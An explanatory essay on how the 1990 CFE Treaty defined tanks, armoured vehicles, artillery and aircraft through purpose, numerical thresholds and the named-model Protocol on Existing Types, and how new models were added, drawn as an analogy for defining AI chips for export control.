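# Definitions and named models: the CFE Treaty's Protocol on Existing Types, and how AI chips are defined for control

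## What the CFE Treaty limited, and why it had to define its weapons

Twenty-two states signed the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (CFE) in Paris on 19 November 1990. It capped the number of tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery pieces, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that the members of each alliance, NATO and the Warsaw Pact, could together keep in Europe. The parties wanted equal and lower numbers, and above all to remove the means of launching a surprise attack or a large offensive.

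To cap tanks, the parties to the CFE Treaty had to agree on what a tank was. They put technical definitions in the treaty's second article and listed equipment models by name in an attached Protocol on Existing Types. Governments that want to restrict the computer chips that train and run AI models face the same drafting problem, because they have to specify which chips they mean.

### Parties, area and ceilings

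Sixteen of the signatories belonged to NATO, including the United States and Canada. The other six, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland, Romania and the Soviet Union, belonged to the Warsaw Pact. East Germany had negotiated as a 23rd state until German unification on 3 October 1990. The drafters deliberately did not make either alliance a party to the treaty. The State Department explained in its analysis, sent to the Senate with the White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1991), that each state had its own obligations, which would therefore survive the end of either alliance. This soon mattered, because the Warsaw Pact ceased to exist as a military alliance on 31 March 1991, before the treaty came into force.

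The limits applied only in the "area of application", which was the parties' land territory in Europe, including islands, from the Atlantic to the Urals. Soviet territory counted as far east as the Ural River and the Caspian Sea, and Turkish territory counted only north and west of an agreed line. The limits did not cover a Soviet tank in Siberia or an American tank in Texas.

Within 40 months of the treaty's entry into force, each group had to reduce its weapons to the ceilings below. The last column follows from the "sufficiency rule", which limited any single state to about a third of the two groups' combined limit. According to the State Department, only the Soviet Union had forces large enough to be affected by this rule.

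| Category | Ceiling for each group | Of which in active units | Most that one state could hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 16,500 | 13,300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 27,300 | 20,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 17,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | no separate limit | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | no separate limit | 1,500 |

The treaty also set limits within these totals. Of the 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, at most 18,000 could be infantry fighting vehicles or "heavy armament combat vehicles" (armoured vehicles with a gun of tank calibre that do not qualify as tanks), and at most 1,500 could be heavy armament vehicles. Tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery had ceilings by zone. The tightest applied to Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and the Benelux countries, where each group could keep at most 7,500 tanks in active units.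 States had to destroy whatever exceeded the limits or, within set quotas, convert it to other uses.

### What counted, and what states only had to report

Equipment "limited by the Treaty" means the five categories in the table, which counted toward the limits. Equipment "subject to the Treaty" also includes trainer aircraft, combat support helicopters, unarmed transport helicopters, bridge-laying vehicles and "look-alikes". The parties exchanged information on all of this equipment but mostly did not limit the added types, although bridge-layers in active units had a small cap. A look-alike has the same chassis as a troop carrier and resembles it from outside, but cannot carry an infantry squad. An inspector could easily mistake one for a troop carrier, which is a good reason to make its owner declare it.

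"In service" covers equipment of these kinds inside the area of application, unless an internal security force holds it or one of the treaty's exceptions applies, such as those for vehicles still in the factory, in a historical collection, or awaiting disposal or export. The State Department warns in its analysis that being in service is not the same as counting against the ceilings. Tanks in a paramilitary force counted even though they were not "in service", while up to 100 Soviet Mi-24 helicopters of two particular versions were in service but did not count. The term matters more for reporting, because when a new model entered service, its owner had to tell the other parties.

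The Joint Consultative Group, a body in Vienna on which every party had a seat, settled disputes and ambiguities, dealt with complaints about compliance and kept the lists of models up to date. It held two regular sessions a year and could make a decision only if no party objected.

### What became of the treaty

The Soviet Union had broken up by the time the treaty came into force in November 1992. Its successors had divided the Soviet share among themselves at Tashkent that May, with a ceiling of 6,400 tanks for Russia and 4,080 for Ukraine. The number of parties rose to 30. Under the treaty, the two sides got rid of more than 72,000 pieces of equipment, according to *NATO Allies Suspend Participation in CFE Treaty* (Giveh and Kimball, 2023).

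The trouble began in 1999, when the parties signed an adapted version that replaced the ceilings for each bloc with ceilings for each state. NATO's members would not ratify it while Russian troops remained in Moldova and Georgia. Russia rejected this condition and complained that the Baltic states and Slovenia were not bound by the limits. In July 2007 it announced that it would suspend the treaty. That December it stopped supplying data and admitting inspectors, according to a chronology kept by NTI, an American non-profit. Russia kept its seat in the Joint Consultative Group until March 2015, when its representative in Vienna called the withdrawal complete, according to *A Treaty That Ended the Cold War in Europe Is Denounced* (Felgenhauer, 2015). Legally, Russia remained a party until 7 November 2023, when the formal notice it had given on 9 June took effect. Norway's ambassador gave both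 dates to the Joint Consultative Group in *Statement on the Norwegian suspension of the CFE treaty* (Karlsen, 2023).

On the day Russia left, NATO announced that its members that were parties to the treaty intended to suspend it "for as long as necessary". Sullivan (2023), in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension*, said the United States would do so from 7 December, on the legal ground of a fundamental change of circumstances. A state that has only suspended the treaty can resume participation later and, as Giveh and Kimball note, can keep exchanging data voluntarily in the meantime. Belarus suspended its participation in May 2024, which TRT World's *Belarus suspends participation in European military treaty* describes as matching Russia's step.

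Ukraine kept applying the treaty longest. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Suspends Document Setting Limits Under Treaty on Conventional Armaments* reports that in September 2026 President Zelensky suspended by decree a 1996 document on limits in the treaty's flank zones. On 28 September he sent parliament a bill to suspend the treaty itself. The Ukrainian commentator Vyshnevsky (2026), in *Не минуло й трьох років. Чому Україна тільки зараз виходить із договору*, calls the delay a historical absurdity and says that Ukraine had for several years been the only country in Europe for which the treaty still operated.

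These disputes were about Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova, the flank limits, NATO's enlargement and finally the war in Ukraine. They were not about what counts as a tank, so the treaty's collapse is weak evidence either way about how well its definitions worked.

### Rival definitions in 1990

In earlier talks, from 1973 to 1989, the two alliances negotiated over troop levels in Central Europe without reaching agreement. One commentator, Felgenhauer, attributes this to Moscow's refusal to accept Western assessments of its forces. He also describes how Gorbachev accepted the Western estimates of heavy weapons in 1989, which removed one obstacle to agreement. The two sides still had to agree on what they were counting, because their armies had built, bought and inherited very different machines. When President Bush sent the treaty to the Senate, he listed definitions first among the difficult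 technical issues.

Classification also affected how many weapons each group of states had to destroy. If a vehicle counted as a tank and its group was already at the tank ceiling, the group had to scrap another tank to make room for it.

In July 1990, while the talks were still under way, Houser, an analyst at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, compared the two alliances' drafts in *Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (Houser, 1990). The drafts differed widely on how to define a tank. Both described a self-propelled armoured vehicle with heavy firepower, good cross-country mobility and protection. The Warsaw Pact's draft added little else, while NATO's set numerical thresholds. It defined existing tanks as tracked vehicles of at least 13 tonnes with a turret gun of at least 75 millimetres, and it would have counted future wheeled vehicles as tanks from 20 tonnes upwards.

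A ten-tonne tracked vehicle with a 90-millimetre gun was plainly not a tank under NATO's draft, but it might have been one under the Warsaw Pact's draft, depending on how much firepower and protection somebody thought a tank should have.

The East eventually agreed to use a numerical threshold, but the two sides then disagreed about wheeled vehicles. Eastern negotiators wanted any combat vehicle of at least 13 tonnes, tracked or wheeled, to count as a tank. NATO accepted 13 tonnes for tracked vehicles but insisted on 20 for wheeled ones. According to Houser, this was because France and Italy wanted to build heavy wheeled vehicles with big guns, and NATO did not want to destroy tanks to make up for them. Under NATO's proposal, wheeled vehicles between 13 and 20 tonnes would have counted as heavy armament combat vehicles, which had a looser limit. The East objected that NATO could then build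 them in large numbers. NATO, which had about 2,000, offered to stop at 3,000. The final treaty sets the threshold at 16.5 tonnes, with no higher figure for new wheeled vehicles, and caps heavy armament combat vehicles at 1,500, half of what NATO had offered.

Infantry fighting vehicles caused a related dispute. NATO's draft split armoured combat vehicles into three kinds, which made it possible to propose a limit of 14,000 on the two better-armed kinds together. The Soviet Union, which had 19,000 infantry fighting vehicles, resisted. The Warsaw Pact's draft had a single broad definition of an armoured combat vehicle, with no subcategories to which such a limit could apply. The parties eventually agreed on NATO's three kinds and a limit of 18,000, much closer to the Soviet number.

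The definition of artillery changed the ceiling. NATO first proposed a limit of 16,500 pieces for each alliance and the Warsaw Pact proposed 24,000, both counting only active units. The two sides then agreed to define artillery as systems of 100 millimetres and above, and Houser put a ceiling based on the new definition at between 18,500 and 19,000, or somewhat more with stored weapons included. If Houser was restating NATO's figure, as seems most likely, the new definition raised the ceiling by at least 2,000 pieces for each alliance.

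Aircraft were harder still to define, because the two sides disagreed about whether a plane's mission should matter. The Warsaw Pact wanted to limit only planes with offensive missions, and its draft covered aircraft built to attack "ground targets or ground and air targets". This excluded fighters that could attack only other aircraft, such as the Pact's own air-defence interceptors, which numbered about 1,800. Soviet officials argued that they needed the interceptors to protect missile silos against Western bombers and cruise missiles. NATO's draft covered any land-based plane able to drop bombs, fire missiles or use guns, whatever its mission, though in February 1990 NATO offered each side a separate allowance of 500 interceptors. The final definition is close to NATO's. It covers aircraft that can engage "targets", with no mention of whether the targets are on the ground or in the air.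 It excludes primary trainers, and the parties dealt with land-based naval aircraft in a separate political declaration.

### Purpose, characteristics and name

Behind these disputes lie three ways of writing down what a rule covers.

A drafter can define a weapon by its purpose. The treaty defines an armoured personnel carrier as a vehicle "designed and equipped to transport a combat infantry squad". This wording covers machines that nobody has built yet, and an engineer cannot escape it by making a vehicle half a tonne lighter. But purpose cannot be measured the way weight can. The owner can always claim that a vehicle is for something else, as the argument over interceptors shows, and then somebody needs the authority to decide.

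When weapons are defined by measurable characteristics, such as the 100-millimetre calibre threshold for artillery, their classification doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. An inspector can measure a weapon and get the same answer as its owner. Negotiators argue beforehand over where to set the threshold, because it determines whose equipment escapes the limits, as in the dispute over the French and Italian wheeled vehicles. The threshold also excludes weapons that barely differ from those it covers, such as a 99-millimetre mortar.

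A drafter can also define a weapon by naming models, such as the M-60 and T-72 tanks, so that an inspector only has to recognise the model. Both alliances' 1990 drafts provided for an annex of types, so having a list was never controversial. The parties relied almost entirely on the list for primary trainer aircraft. Article II does not define the term, and the only working definition is in the heading above the named models. The drawback of naming models is that the list goes out of date, since a list from November 1990 cannot include a tank that enters service in 1995 unless somebody has a duty to add it.

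A rule about AI chips can cover chips meant for training AI models, chips above a stated computing rate, or a named chip such as the Nvidia H100. The CFE parties combined all three methods for tanks, defining them by purpose, by measurable thresholds and by model name.

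## How the definitions and the list of models worked together

The negotiators had definitions before they had a list, and later used the agreed definitions to decide which existing equipment belonged on it. Houser dates the first definitions to the round of talks that ended in October 1989, about a year before the signing. The battle tank is the best example because the State Department explained its definition to the Senate in unusual detail.

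### The parts of the tank definition

Article II of the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* starts by describing a battle tank in general terms. It is a self-propelled armoured fighting vehicle with heavy firepower, mainly from a high-velocity gun aimed directly at the target. It has high cross-country mobility and a high level of self-protection, and its main job is not carrying troops. Such vehicles are the principal weapon of tank formations. This description includes no numbers, so two armies could disagree about how much protection is "high".

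The numbers follow in a separate paragraph. Battle tanks are tracked, weigh at least 16.5 tonnes unladen, and have a gun of at least 75 millimetres that can turn through 360 degrees. The definition of unladen weight excludes ammunition, fuel, tools, the crew and their kit, and removable reactive armour (explosive blocks bolted to the hull to disrupt incoming warheads). A vehicle therefore stays in the same class whether it is loaded or empty, and adding two tonnes of reactive armour to a 16-tonne vehicle would not make it a tank.

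Under the definition's final sentence, any wheeled fighting vehicle "entering into service" that meets all the other criteria is also a battle tank. The negotiators had the Italian Centauro in mind, which was still under development. Wheeled vehicles that armies already had in 1990 stayed outside the tank category, whatever they weighed.

Koulik and Kokoski (1991), in *Verification of the CFE Treaty*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describe the treaty's definitions as a mixture of technical characteristics and military functions. The tank definition needs both. The American M109 howitzer would count as a tank on technical characteristics alone, since it is a tracked, armoured vehicle of well over 16.5 tonnes with a 155-millimetre gun in a turret that turns full circle. The general description of a tank's function excludes it, because the M109 mostly lobs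 shells at targets its crew cannot see, and the Protocol lists it as artillery. Without the technical characteristics, the definition would have been as vague as the Warsaw Pact's 1990 draft.

The drafters defined artillery in the same way. They described weapons that deliver "primarily indirect fire", set a threshold of 100 millimetres, and added a sentence about future direct-fire guns that can also fire effectively at targets out of sight. They defined armoured combat vehicles very broadly, as self-propelled armoured vehicles that can travel cross-country, with three subcategories: personnel carriers, infantry fighting vehicles and heavy armament combat vehicles.

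The last of these subcategories backs up the tank definition by covering any armoured combat vehicle of at least 6 tonnes with a direct-fire gun of at least 75 millimetres that does not belong in one of the other classes. A tank lightened to 16.4 tonnes would therefore count as a heavy armament combat vehicle, and each group of states could have only 1,500 of those, compared with 20,000 tanks.

Using a smaller gun works better. Suppose somebody builds a 40-tonne tracked vehicle with a very powerful 60-millimetre gun and no room for infantry. The gun is too small for the vehicle to count as a tank or a heavy armament combat vehicle, and without room for a squad it fits neither of the troop-carrying subcategories. Under the numerical thresholds and the subcategories, none of the treaty's ceilings would apply to it.

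### Whether the description overrides the numbers

The State Department considered a vehicle almost exactly like this one in the analysis that the White House sent to the Senate. It called the tank definition "hierarchical" and argued that the general description takes precedence over the numbers and over the sentence about wheels. It said that a new vehicle that did a tank's job with a gun smaller than 75 millimetres but more capable "might very well be deemed a battle tank". The Joint Consultative Group in Vienna could take up the case and, by consensus, change the numbers to cover the vehicle.

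On this account, the negotiators developed the numbers to sort the vehicles that existed in 1990, and every tank on the original list meets them. The general description was for vehicles that nobody had designed yet.

The State Department's textual evidence for this reading is that the paragraph with the numbers is indented beneath the paragraph with the description. Its analysis says the drafters did this to show which paragraph took precedence. An indent is weak evidence for that. A transcript of the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* on the American website GlobalSecurity runs the two paragraphs together, so anyone relying on that copy cannot see the indent. The wording doesn't help the argument much either, because the second paragraph begins "Battle tanks are tracked armoured fighting vehicles", which sounds like a requirement. The analysis is also one government's explanation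 to its own legislature, and the other 21 signatories did not sign it.

Even if the reading is right, the rule would matter less than "takes precedence" suggests. Any party could block a decision, so the owner of the new vehicle could keep its 60-millimetre tank out of the tank category by objecting. Changing the numbers might also have required a treaty amendment, which needed every state's approval and then ratification, because the Joint Consultative Group could make only minor administrative or technical improvements by itself. The State Department counts updates to the list of models as minor, but it does not say the same of a new calibre threshold. A change to a number in Article II that brings a whole class of vehicles under a ceiling is hard to describe as administrative.

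The same analysis gives the general description of an armoured combat vehicle precedence over the three subcategories, but the Soviet BRDM-2 shows a practical difficulty with this reading. The BRDM-2, a scout car with a crew of four and two machine guns, is self-propelled, armoured and able to cross country, but it fits none of the subcategories. The Soviet army had it in large numbers in 1990 and the Protocol does not list it, so the parties evidently did not think that meeting the general description was enough. It seems safer to treat the general description as grounds for reopening the numbers than as a rule that covers vehicles by itself. It would still have some value, since a state that blocked the change would have to explain to 21 others why a vehicle that does a tank's job should not count as one.

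### Two sections, two columns and a type rule

The Protocol on Existing Types has two sets of lists. Section I names the types that count against the ceilings. Section II names types that states had to report and open to inspection but did not have to count, such as look-alikes and primary trainer aircraft. It also covers unarmed transport helicopters. The only definitions of the trainers and these helicopters are in the headings of their lists, and the heading for the helicopters describes them as "not equipped for the employment of weapons".

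Most of the lists have two columns without headings. In the tank list, the left-hand column has 15 entries, from the M-1 to the T-72, and the right-hand column has nine, from the T-34 to the Romanian TR-580. The T-54, T-55 and T-72 appear in both, so the list names 21 types in all. According to the State Department's analysis of the Protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists keeps online, the left-hand column generally corresponds to NATO's equipment and the right-hand column to the Warsaw Pact's, although the 22 states never formally agreed on that. Soviet tanks appear in the left-hand column because Germany had taken over East Germany's army less than seven weeks before the signing. The text gives the columns no legal effect. The rule printed under each list covers the whole list, so a T-72 counts as a tank regardless of which state owns it.

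A sentence below the tank list, which the State Department calls the type rule, counts all models and versions of a listed type as tanks of that type. The entry "M-60" therefore covers the M-60A1, the M-60A1 RISE/Passive and the M-60A3, all slightly modified versions of the same American tank. The drafters wanted to avoid long lists of variants. The rule also prevents a state from taking its M-60s off the list by fitting new sights and giving them a new number.

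Article II defines 25 terms but not "type", and the lists don't separate types from versions consistently. The closely related T-54 and T-55 have separate entries, while the American M2 and M3 Bradley share one. The Soviet Su-17 and its export versions, the Su-20 and Su-22, each have an entry. For most equipment this doesn't affect the count, since an aircraft on the list counts once whether it is listed as a type or a version.

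How the type rule is read matters when versions of the same vehicle belong in different categories. The Dutch YPR-765 is on the list of personnel carriers, while the version with a cannon, the "YPR-765 (25mm)", is on the list of infantry fighting vehicles. The British AFV 432 and AFV 432 Rarden are split in the same way. Read literally, the type rule for personnel carriers would also cover the cannon-armed YPR-765. Presumably the more specific entry takes precedence. Otherwise a state could use the type rule to count infantry fighting vehicles as personnel carriers, which would avoid the limit of 18,000 and leave them under only the looser total of 30,000.

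### The BTR-40 and the look-alikes

Armies use the chassis of a troop carrier for command posts, radio vehicles, workshops, mortar carriers and other vehicles. The type rule alone would have counted all of them as troop carriers, so the drafters added an exception for personnel carriers and infantry fighting vehicles. In these two categories, every version of a listed type counts unless Section II lists that version as a look-alike.

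The State Department's analysis, on FAS's site, uses the BTR-40, an old Soviet wheeled carrier, as an example. Section I lists the BTR-40 as a personnel carrier. Section II lists one look-alike under that name, the BTR-40 CP ("CP" seems to mean command post, here and elsewhere in the lists). A state with fifty BTR-40 CPs reports all fifty but counts none. Every other BTR-40 variant counts, even if it looks just like a look-alike or cannot do the job of an ordinary troop carrier.

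An army that replaces the benches in its BTR-40s with radios still has the same number of armoured combat vehicles under the treaty. Even if the converted vehicles meet Article II's definition of a look-alike, they count until every other party agrees to list them by name in Section II.

Some carriers have many more exemptions than others. The BTR-40 has one, while the American M113 has 21, including artillery observation vehicles, command posts and several mortar carriers. One version of the Czechoslovak and Polish OT-64 carrier is listed only as "PROPAGANDA". In some cases, a vehicle is exempt but its weapon still counts. The M106, a mortar carrier on the M113's chassis, is a look-alike and so does not count as an armoured combat vehicle, but its 107-millimetre mortar counts as artillery because it is listed in Section I. The versions with an 81-millimetre mortar do not count in either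 category, because the mortar is below the 100-millimetre threshold for artillery.

Heavy armament combat vehicles have no look-alikes, so the plain type rule applies to them. For attack helicopters, the drafters made the rule subject to a separate protocol, which exempts up to 100 Soviet Mi-24s. It also covers helicopters such as the Mi-8 and the American OH-58 Kiowa, which are listed both as multi-purpose attack helicopters in Section I and as combat support helicopters in Section II. The names of these helicopters therefore show only that their equipment needs to be checked. The owner assigns each model or version to one of the two categories according to the weapons it can use, and inspectors may look inside those declared as combat support.

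### Whether the list or the definition governs

Article II and the Protocol are both integral parts of the treaty, and neither contains a rule for resolving conflicts between them.

There is a good textual argument that the definitions, not the lists, decide what the ceilings cover. Article III of the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* applies the ceilings to all tanks, armoured combat vehicles and so on "as defined in Article II", and does not mention the lists. States had to notify the others of any new type that met a definition, so the definition determined what belonged on the list. They could also update the lists without amending the treaty, and it would be strange if governments had agreed to let what a ceiling covered change without ratification. The White House transmittal adds that the ceilings apply to weapons developed in the future, which could not have been on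 the lists in November 1990.

The argument for the list depends on the word "deemed". Every version of a listed type "shall be deemed" to be equipment of that type, and lawyers use that word when they want something treated as a fact whether or not it is one. A BTR-40 full of radios still counts as a personnel carrier, even though it has no room for a squad and so fails the definition.

These two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the lists and the definition settle different cases. A vehicle whose type is in Section I counts, and its owner cannot use the definition to dispute that. If its type is on no list, the definition determines whether it counts. The table shows the four combinations.

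| | Meets a definition in Article II | Does not meet one |
|---|---|---|
| Type is in Section I | M-60A3: counts, as a version of the M-60 | BTR-40 rebuilt with no room for a squad, other than the BTR-40 CP: counts anyway |
| Type is on no list | VBC-90: a heavy armament combat vehicle, exempt only while an internal security force holds it | BRDM-2: does not count |

The VBC-90, a French six-wheeled armoured car, shows that equipment could fall within the treaty without being on the list. MDWiki's *VBC 90* gives its mass as 13.5 tonnes and its gun as 90 millimetres, above the treaty's thresholds of 6 tonnes and 75 millimetres for a heavy armament combat vehicle. Renault developed it for export, according to Military Periscope's *VBC 90 (6 x 6)*, but the largest buyer was the French Gendarmerie, a police force with military status.

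The State Department uses the VBC-90 as its example of equipment that is subject to the treaty but missing from the lists. The lists cover only equipment "in service" with conventional armed forces, and only France's paramilitary forces had the VBC-90. France still had to report it. It was not counted because Article III exempts heavy armament combat vehicles held by internal security forces, not because it was missing from the lists. If France had transferred its VBC-90s to the army, they would have counted immediately under the definition, even before the lists were updated.

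Article III exempts internal security forces' personnel carriers, infantry fighting vehicles, heavy armament vehicles and multi-purpose attack helicopters from the count, but not their tanks. A tank type that only a paramilitary force owned would therefore count against the ceiling without qualifying for the list. The State Department does not name such a tank, and there may not have been one.

The list and the definitions can conflict when Article II expressly excludes a version of a listed type, as it does with armoured ambulances. Because the Geneva Convention of 1949 gives ambulances a special status, Article II provides that ambulance versions of personnel carriers are neither armoured combat vehicles nor look-alikes. But an M113 ambulance is a version of the M113, and Section II does not list it as a look-alike, so it counts by the letter of the type rule. The definition must prevail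 here, or the sentence about ambulances would have no effect on any listed carrier. For the same reason, the State Department's statement that all the other variants of the BTR-40 count is slightly too broad.

For training aircraft, the list took precedence over the definition. The Soviet Union and its allies had two-seat training versions of older combat aircraft, such as the MiG-21U, and some of these had never carried weapons. It is doubtful that an aircraft with no weapons is "armed and equipped to engage targets", as Article II requires, although the definition also covers versions of combat aircraft that perform other military functions. The parties wrote a separate protocol for seven named training versions and allowed each state to remove up to 550 such aircraft from the count. According to the analysis on FAS's site, every one of them counted until its owner had certified it as unarmed,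 even if it had no weapons to remove.

In both cases the parties had written a provision for the particular machine, and it took precedence over any general rule. Without such a provision, a vehicle counted if its model was listed, and a state that thought the result absurd had to get the other parties to agree to an exception.

### How little technical data the parties exchanged

For every type on the lists, the owner had to give the other parties photographs and a few technical facts, which are listed in an annex to the Protocol. The entry for a tank has four items: the type, the name its own army uses for it, the calibre of the main gun and the unladen weight. The entry for a combat aircraft has only the first two, the type and the national name. The next table compares what each state supplied, beyond the type and national name, with the weights and calibres in the definitions.

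| Category | Weights and calibres in the definition | Data supplied beyond the two names |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 16.5 tonnes, 75 mm | Main gun calibre, unladen weight |
| Heavy armament combat vehicles | 6 tonnes, 75 mm | Main gun calibre, unladen weight |
| Infantry fighting vehicles | Cannon of at least 20 mm | Type and calibre of armaments |
| Personnel carriers | Weapon under 20 mm, "as a rule" | Type and calibre of armaments, if any |
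| Look-alikes | No gun of 20 mm or more | Type and calibre of armaments, if any |
| Artillery | 100 mm | Calibre |
| Primary trainer aircraft | None | Type of armaments, if any |
| Combat aircraft, all helicopters, bridge-layers | None | None |

The two right-hand columns match closely. The parties asked for a weight where the definition has a weight threshold, a calibre where it has a calibre threshold, and almost nothing else. These data were enough to check a vehicle against the numerical thresholds but not against the general description, since no state had to report its tanks' speed, armour or muzzle velocity. States also did not have to report how many soldiers fit inside a personnel carrier, which is what distinguishes it from a look-alike. The parties relied on a photograph of the interior for that.

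Classifying aircraft depended almost entirely on the list. The treaty defines a combat aircraft by whether it is armed and equipped to engage targets, with no figure for range, payload or anything else, and the data sheet would not have helped anyone judge whether an aircraft met that definition. An F-16 counted because it was on the list. Relying on the list may have been the only practical course, since armies could disclose the weight of a tank without revealing much, while the capabilities of a combat aircraft are more sensitive. The State Department does not give that as the reason, however.

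Under the Protocol, the parties agreed on the types and the categories of data, but each state was responsible only for the accuracy of the few figures it supplied. The State Department points out that accepting the list did not mean accepting another government's figures. If a state gave the wrong weight for a listed tank, the tank still counted, because the type rule does not depend on weight. A wrong figure could do more harm with a new vehicle close to a threshold, because it could put the vehicle in the wrong category or keep it off the lists entirely.

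The choice of copy matters because so much depends on exact names and calibres. The official British print, in the UK Treaty Series, is the best check on the lists, although the scanned version has small errors, such as "2519" for the 2S19 howitzer. FAS has two transcripts. One, *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990), keeps the left-hand and right-hand columns separate and mostly agrees with the British print. The other lists some artillery under the wrong calibres. It puts the M115, a 203-millimetre howitzer, under 175 millimetres and the 122-millimetre BM-21 rocket launcher under 110. The heading for 300 millimetres has nothing under it because the Smerch launcher, which belongs there, is listed under 280.

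The official text lists the BM-22/27 rocket launcher at 220 millimetres and the Uragan 9P140 at 280. Uragan is the Russian name for the launcher that Western armies called the BM-27, and its rockets measure 220 millimetres, so the parties seem to have listed one weapon twice, once with the wrong calibre. The mistake did not affect the count, because both figures are well above the 100-millimetre threshold and each launcher counted once, under whichever name its owner reported.

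## How new models were notified and added

Section IV of the Protocol on Existing Types required each state to announce new equipment and all the parties together to keep the lists up to date. Both duties applied provisionally from the signing, so no state could bring in a new tank without announcing it while the others were still ratifying the treaty.

### What a state had to announce, and when

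The duty to announce a new model began when it entered service with a state's armed forces inside the area of application. Prototypes on trial did not count, because equipment used only for research and development was not "in service". Tanks kept outside Europe did not count either, so the United States could equip its divisions at home with a new tank for years without notifying anybody. Equipment crossing Europe on its way elsewhere was also exempt if it stayed no more than seven days. The lists could therefore lag well behind production, which was reasonable for a treaty about forces in Europe.

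A state had to announce any new type that met a definition in Article II or fell under a category in the Protocol. The second condition covered primary trainer aircraft and unarmed transport helicopters, which Article II did not define. A state also had to announce any new model or version of a listed type, such as an M-60 with different sights. Such a tank already counted as an M-60 under the type rule, but inspectors needed to know its name and what it looked like.

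The Protocol does not define "new", which could mean new to the lists or new to the country. "New to the lists" seems the better reading, because the notices were meant to keep the lists up to date. When Poland bought Leopard 2 tanks from Germany in 2002, for example, the Leopard 2 had been on the lists for twelve years, so a notice from Poland would have added nothing to them. Poland still had to report the tanks in the annual exchange of data on holdings.

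### Photographs and exemplars

With each announcement, the owner had to send photographs and the few technical facts described earlier. The rules for the photographs were much more detailed than those for the data. The Protocol's annex, on the FAS site, calls for black-and-white prints of 13 by 18 centimetres, in sharp focus, with the vehicle filling at least 80 per cent of the picture's width or height. Each type needed views from one side, the front and above. For the side and front views, the photographer had to hold the camera level with the vehicle and point it squarely at the vehicle's side or front. A gauge with alternating black and white half-metre sections had to stand against the vehicle or close to it.

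These rules allowed anyone with a ruler to measure a vehicle from its photograph. If a seven-metre hull fills 80 per cent of an 18-centimetre print, it measures about 14 centimetres in the picture, and each section of the gauge measures about one centimetre. That is enough to work out the vehicle's length, height or wheel spacing to within a few centimetres, but not to check the calibre of its gun. At that scale, 75 millimetres becomes 1.5 millimetres, and a side view shows the outside of the barrel, not the bore. For calibre, the other parties had to rely on the owner's figure or send an inspector.

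For each type, states chose one model or version as the "exemplar" and photographed it. They needed further pictures only for versions that looked significantly different from outside. On the side view they wrote the technical data and the names of all the versions the pictures represented. An inspector who came across an unfamiliar version of the M-60 could look for its name on the M-60 photograph and compare the tank with the picture.

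A look-alike also needed a photograph of its interior that clearly showed what prevented it from carrying a squad. This photograph was the main evidence for the exemption, but it showed only one vehicle on one date. An army could later put the benches back in other vehicles of the same model, and only an inspection would reveal the change.

The states exchanged the first set of photographs in Vienna on 18 November 1990, the day before the signing.

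### The 60-day limit

After a state announced something new, the parties had to "initiate update actions" as soon as possible, and within 60 days at the latest. In one passage of the analysis that the White House sent to the Senate, the State Department instead wrote that the list had to "be updated no later than 60 days" after the notification.

Starting an update could mean only putting the new model on the agenda of the Joint Consultative Group, but finishing one required that no party object. Under the State Department's wording, a single objection would have put every party in breach on the 61st day, including those that wanted the update.

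The passage is probably a loose summary, since the states signed the Protocol's wording and the State Department follows that wording elsewhere in its analysis. Other parts of the treaty also fit the weaker duty better. Article II required the parties to update the lists "periodically", which suggests they would handle new models in batches. The Joint Consultative Group held only two regular sessions a year, so a 60-day limit on finishing could easily have run out between them unless a party had requested a special session.

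If this reading is right, the parties had a deadline for starting an update but not for finishing it, so they could leave a new model off the lists indefinitely and still comply with Section IV, as long as they had begun to discuss it.

### Updates without ratification

Adding a name to the Protocol would normally have meant amending the treaty, and every state would have had to ratify the amendment. The original treaty took two years to go from signature to entry into force, and a list that took that long to change would always have been out of date.

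Under Article II, updates to the lists are not amendments, so the Joint Consultative Group could adopt them as minor technical matters without sending them to national parliaments.

It is fair to call an addition to Section I "minor", because a new tank that meets the definition counts anyway and listing it mostly settles its name. The word fits Section II less well. When the parties added a version of a troop carrier to the look-alikes, vehicles of that version did not count toward the limits, so an army with 500 of them could buy 500 more troop carriers. No parliament voted on such an addition, but every other government had to accept it.

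The drafters closed one list completely, the list of seven training versions of combat aircraft that states could certify as unarmed. Adding an eighth would have required an amendment.

For everything else, an update needed consensus, and the effect of an objection depended on the kind of equipment entering service. The table is based on the assumption, argued for earlier, that the definition governs a type that is on no list.

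| Equipment entering service | Does it count before the lists change? | What one party can achieve by objecting |
|---|---|---|
| New version of a listed tank | Yes, under the type rule | Nothing that affects the count |
| New type of tank that its owner declares | Yes, under the definition | The name stays off the list, but the tank still counts |
| New command post on the chassis of a listed troop carrier | Yes, as a version of the carrier | The vehicle goes on counting |
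| New vehicle that its owner says meets no definition | The owner leaves it out | The owner can keep it off the lists |

Because the Joint Consultative Group decided by consensus, any party could block an exemption that an owner wanted. If an owner denied that a new vehicle came under the treaty, the other parties could demand an explanation in the group, and the owner had to give one, but they could not outvote it.

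This arrangement suited 1990 better than it would have suited a period of rapid change in weapons. Most vehicles that armies were likely to introduce over the next decade were new versions of listed types, and these counted by default. The owner's veto mattered mainly for an entirely new kind of vehicle.

### What the adapted treaty would have changed

The parties left the Protocol on Existing Types almost unchanged when they agreed to adapt the treaty in 1999. The *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999), negotiated within the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), replaces the protocols on information exchange and inspection in full. But it keeps the 1990 definitions of the five limited categories, and none of its 31 articles is devoted to amending the Protocol on Existing Types. The Joint Consultative Group would have kept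 its duty to update the lists.

The agreement deletes the definition of a "group of States Parties", which would have removed the last reason for printing the lists in two columns. Its inspection rules require inspectors to report the "number and type, model or version" of the equipment they see, which they could do reliably only if the names and photographs were up to date.

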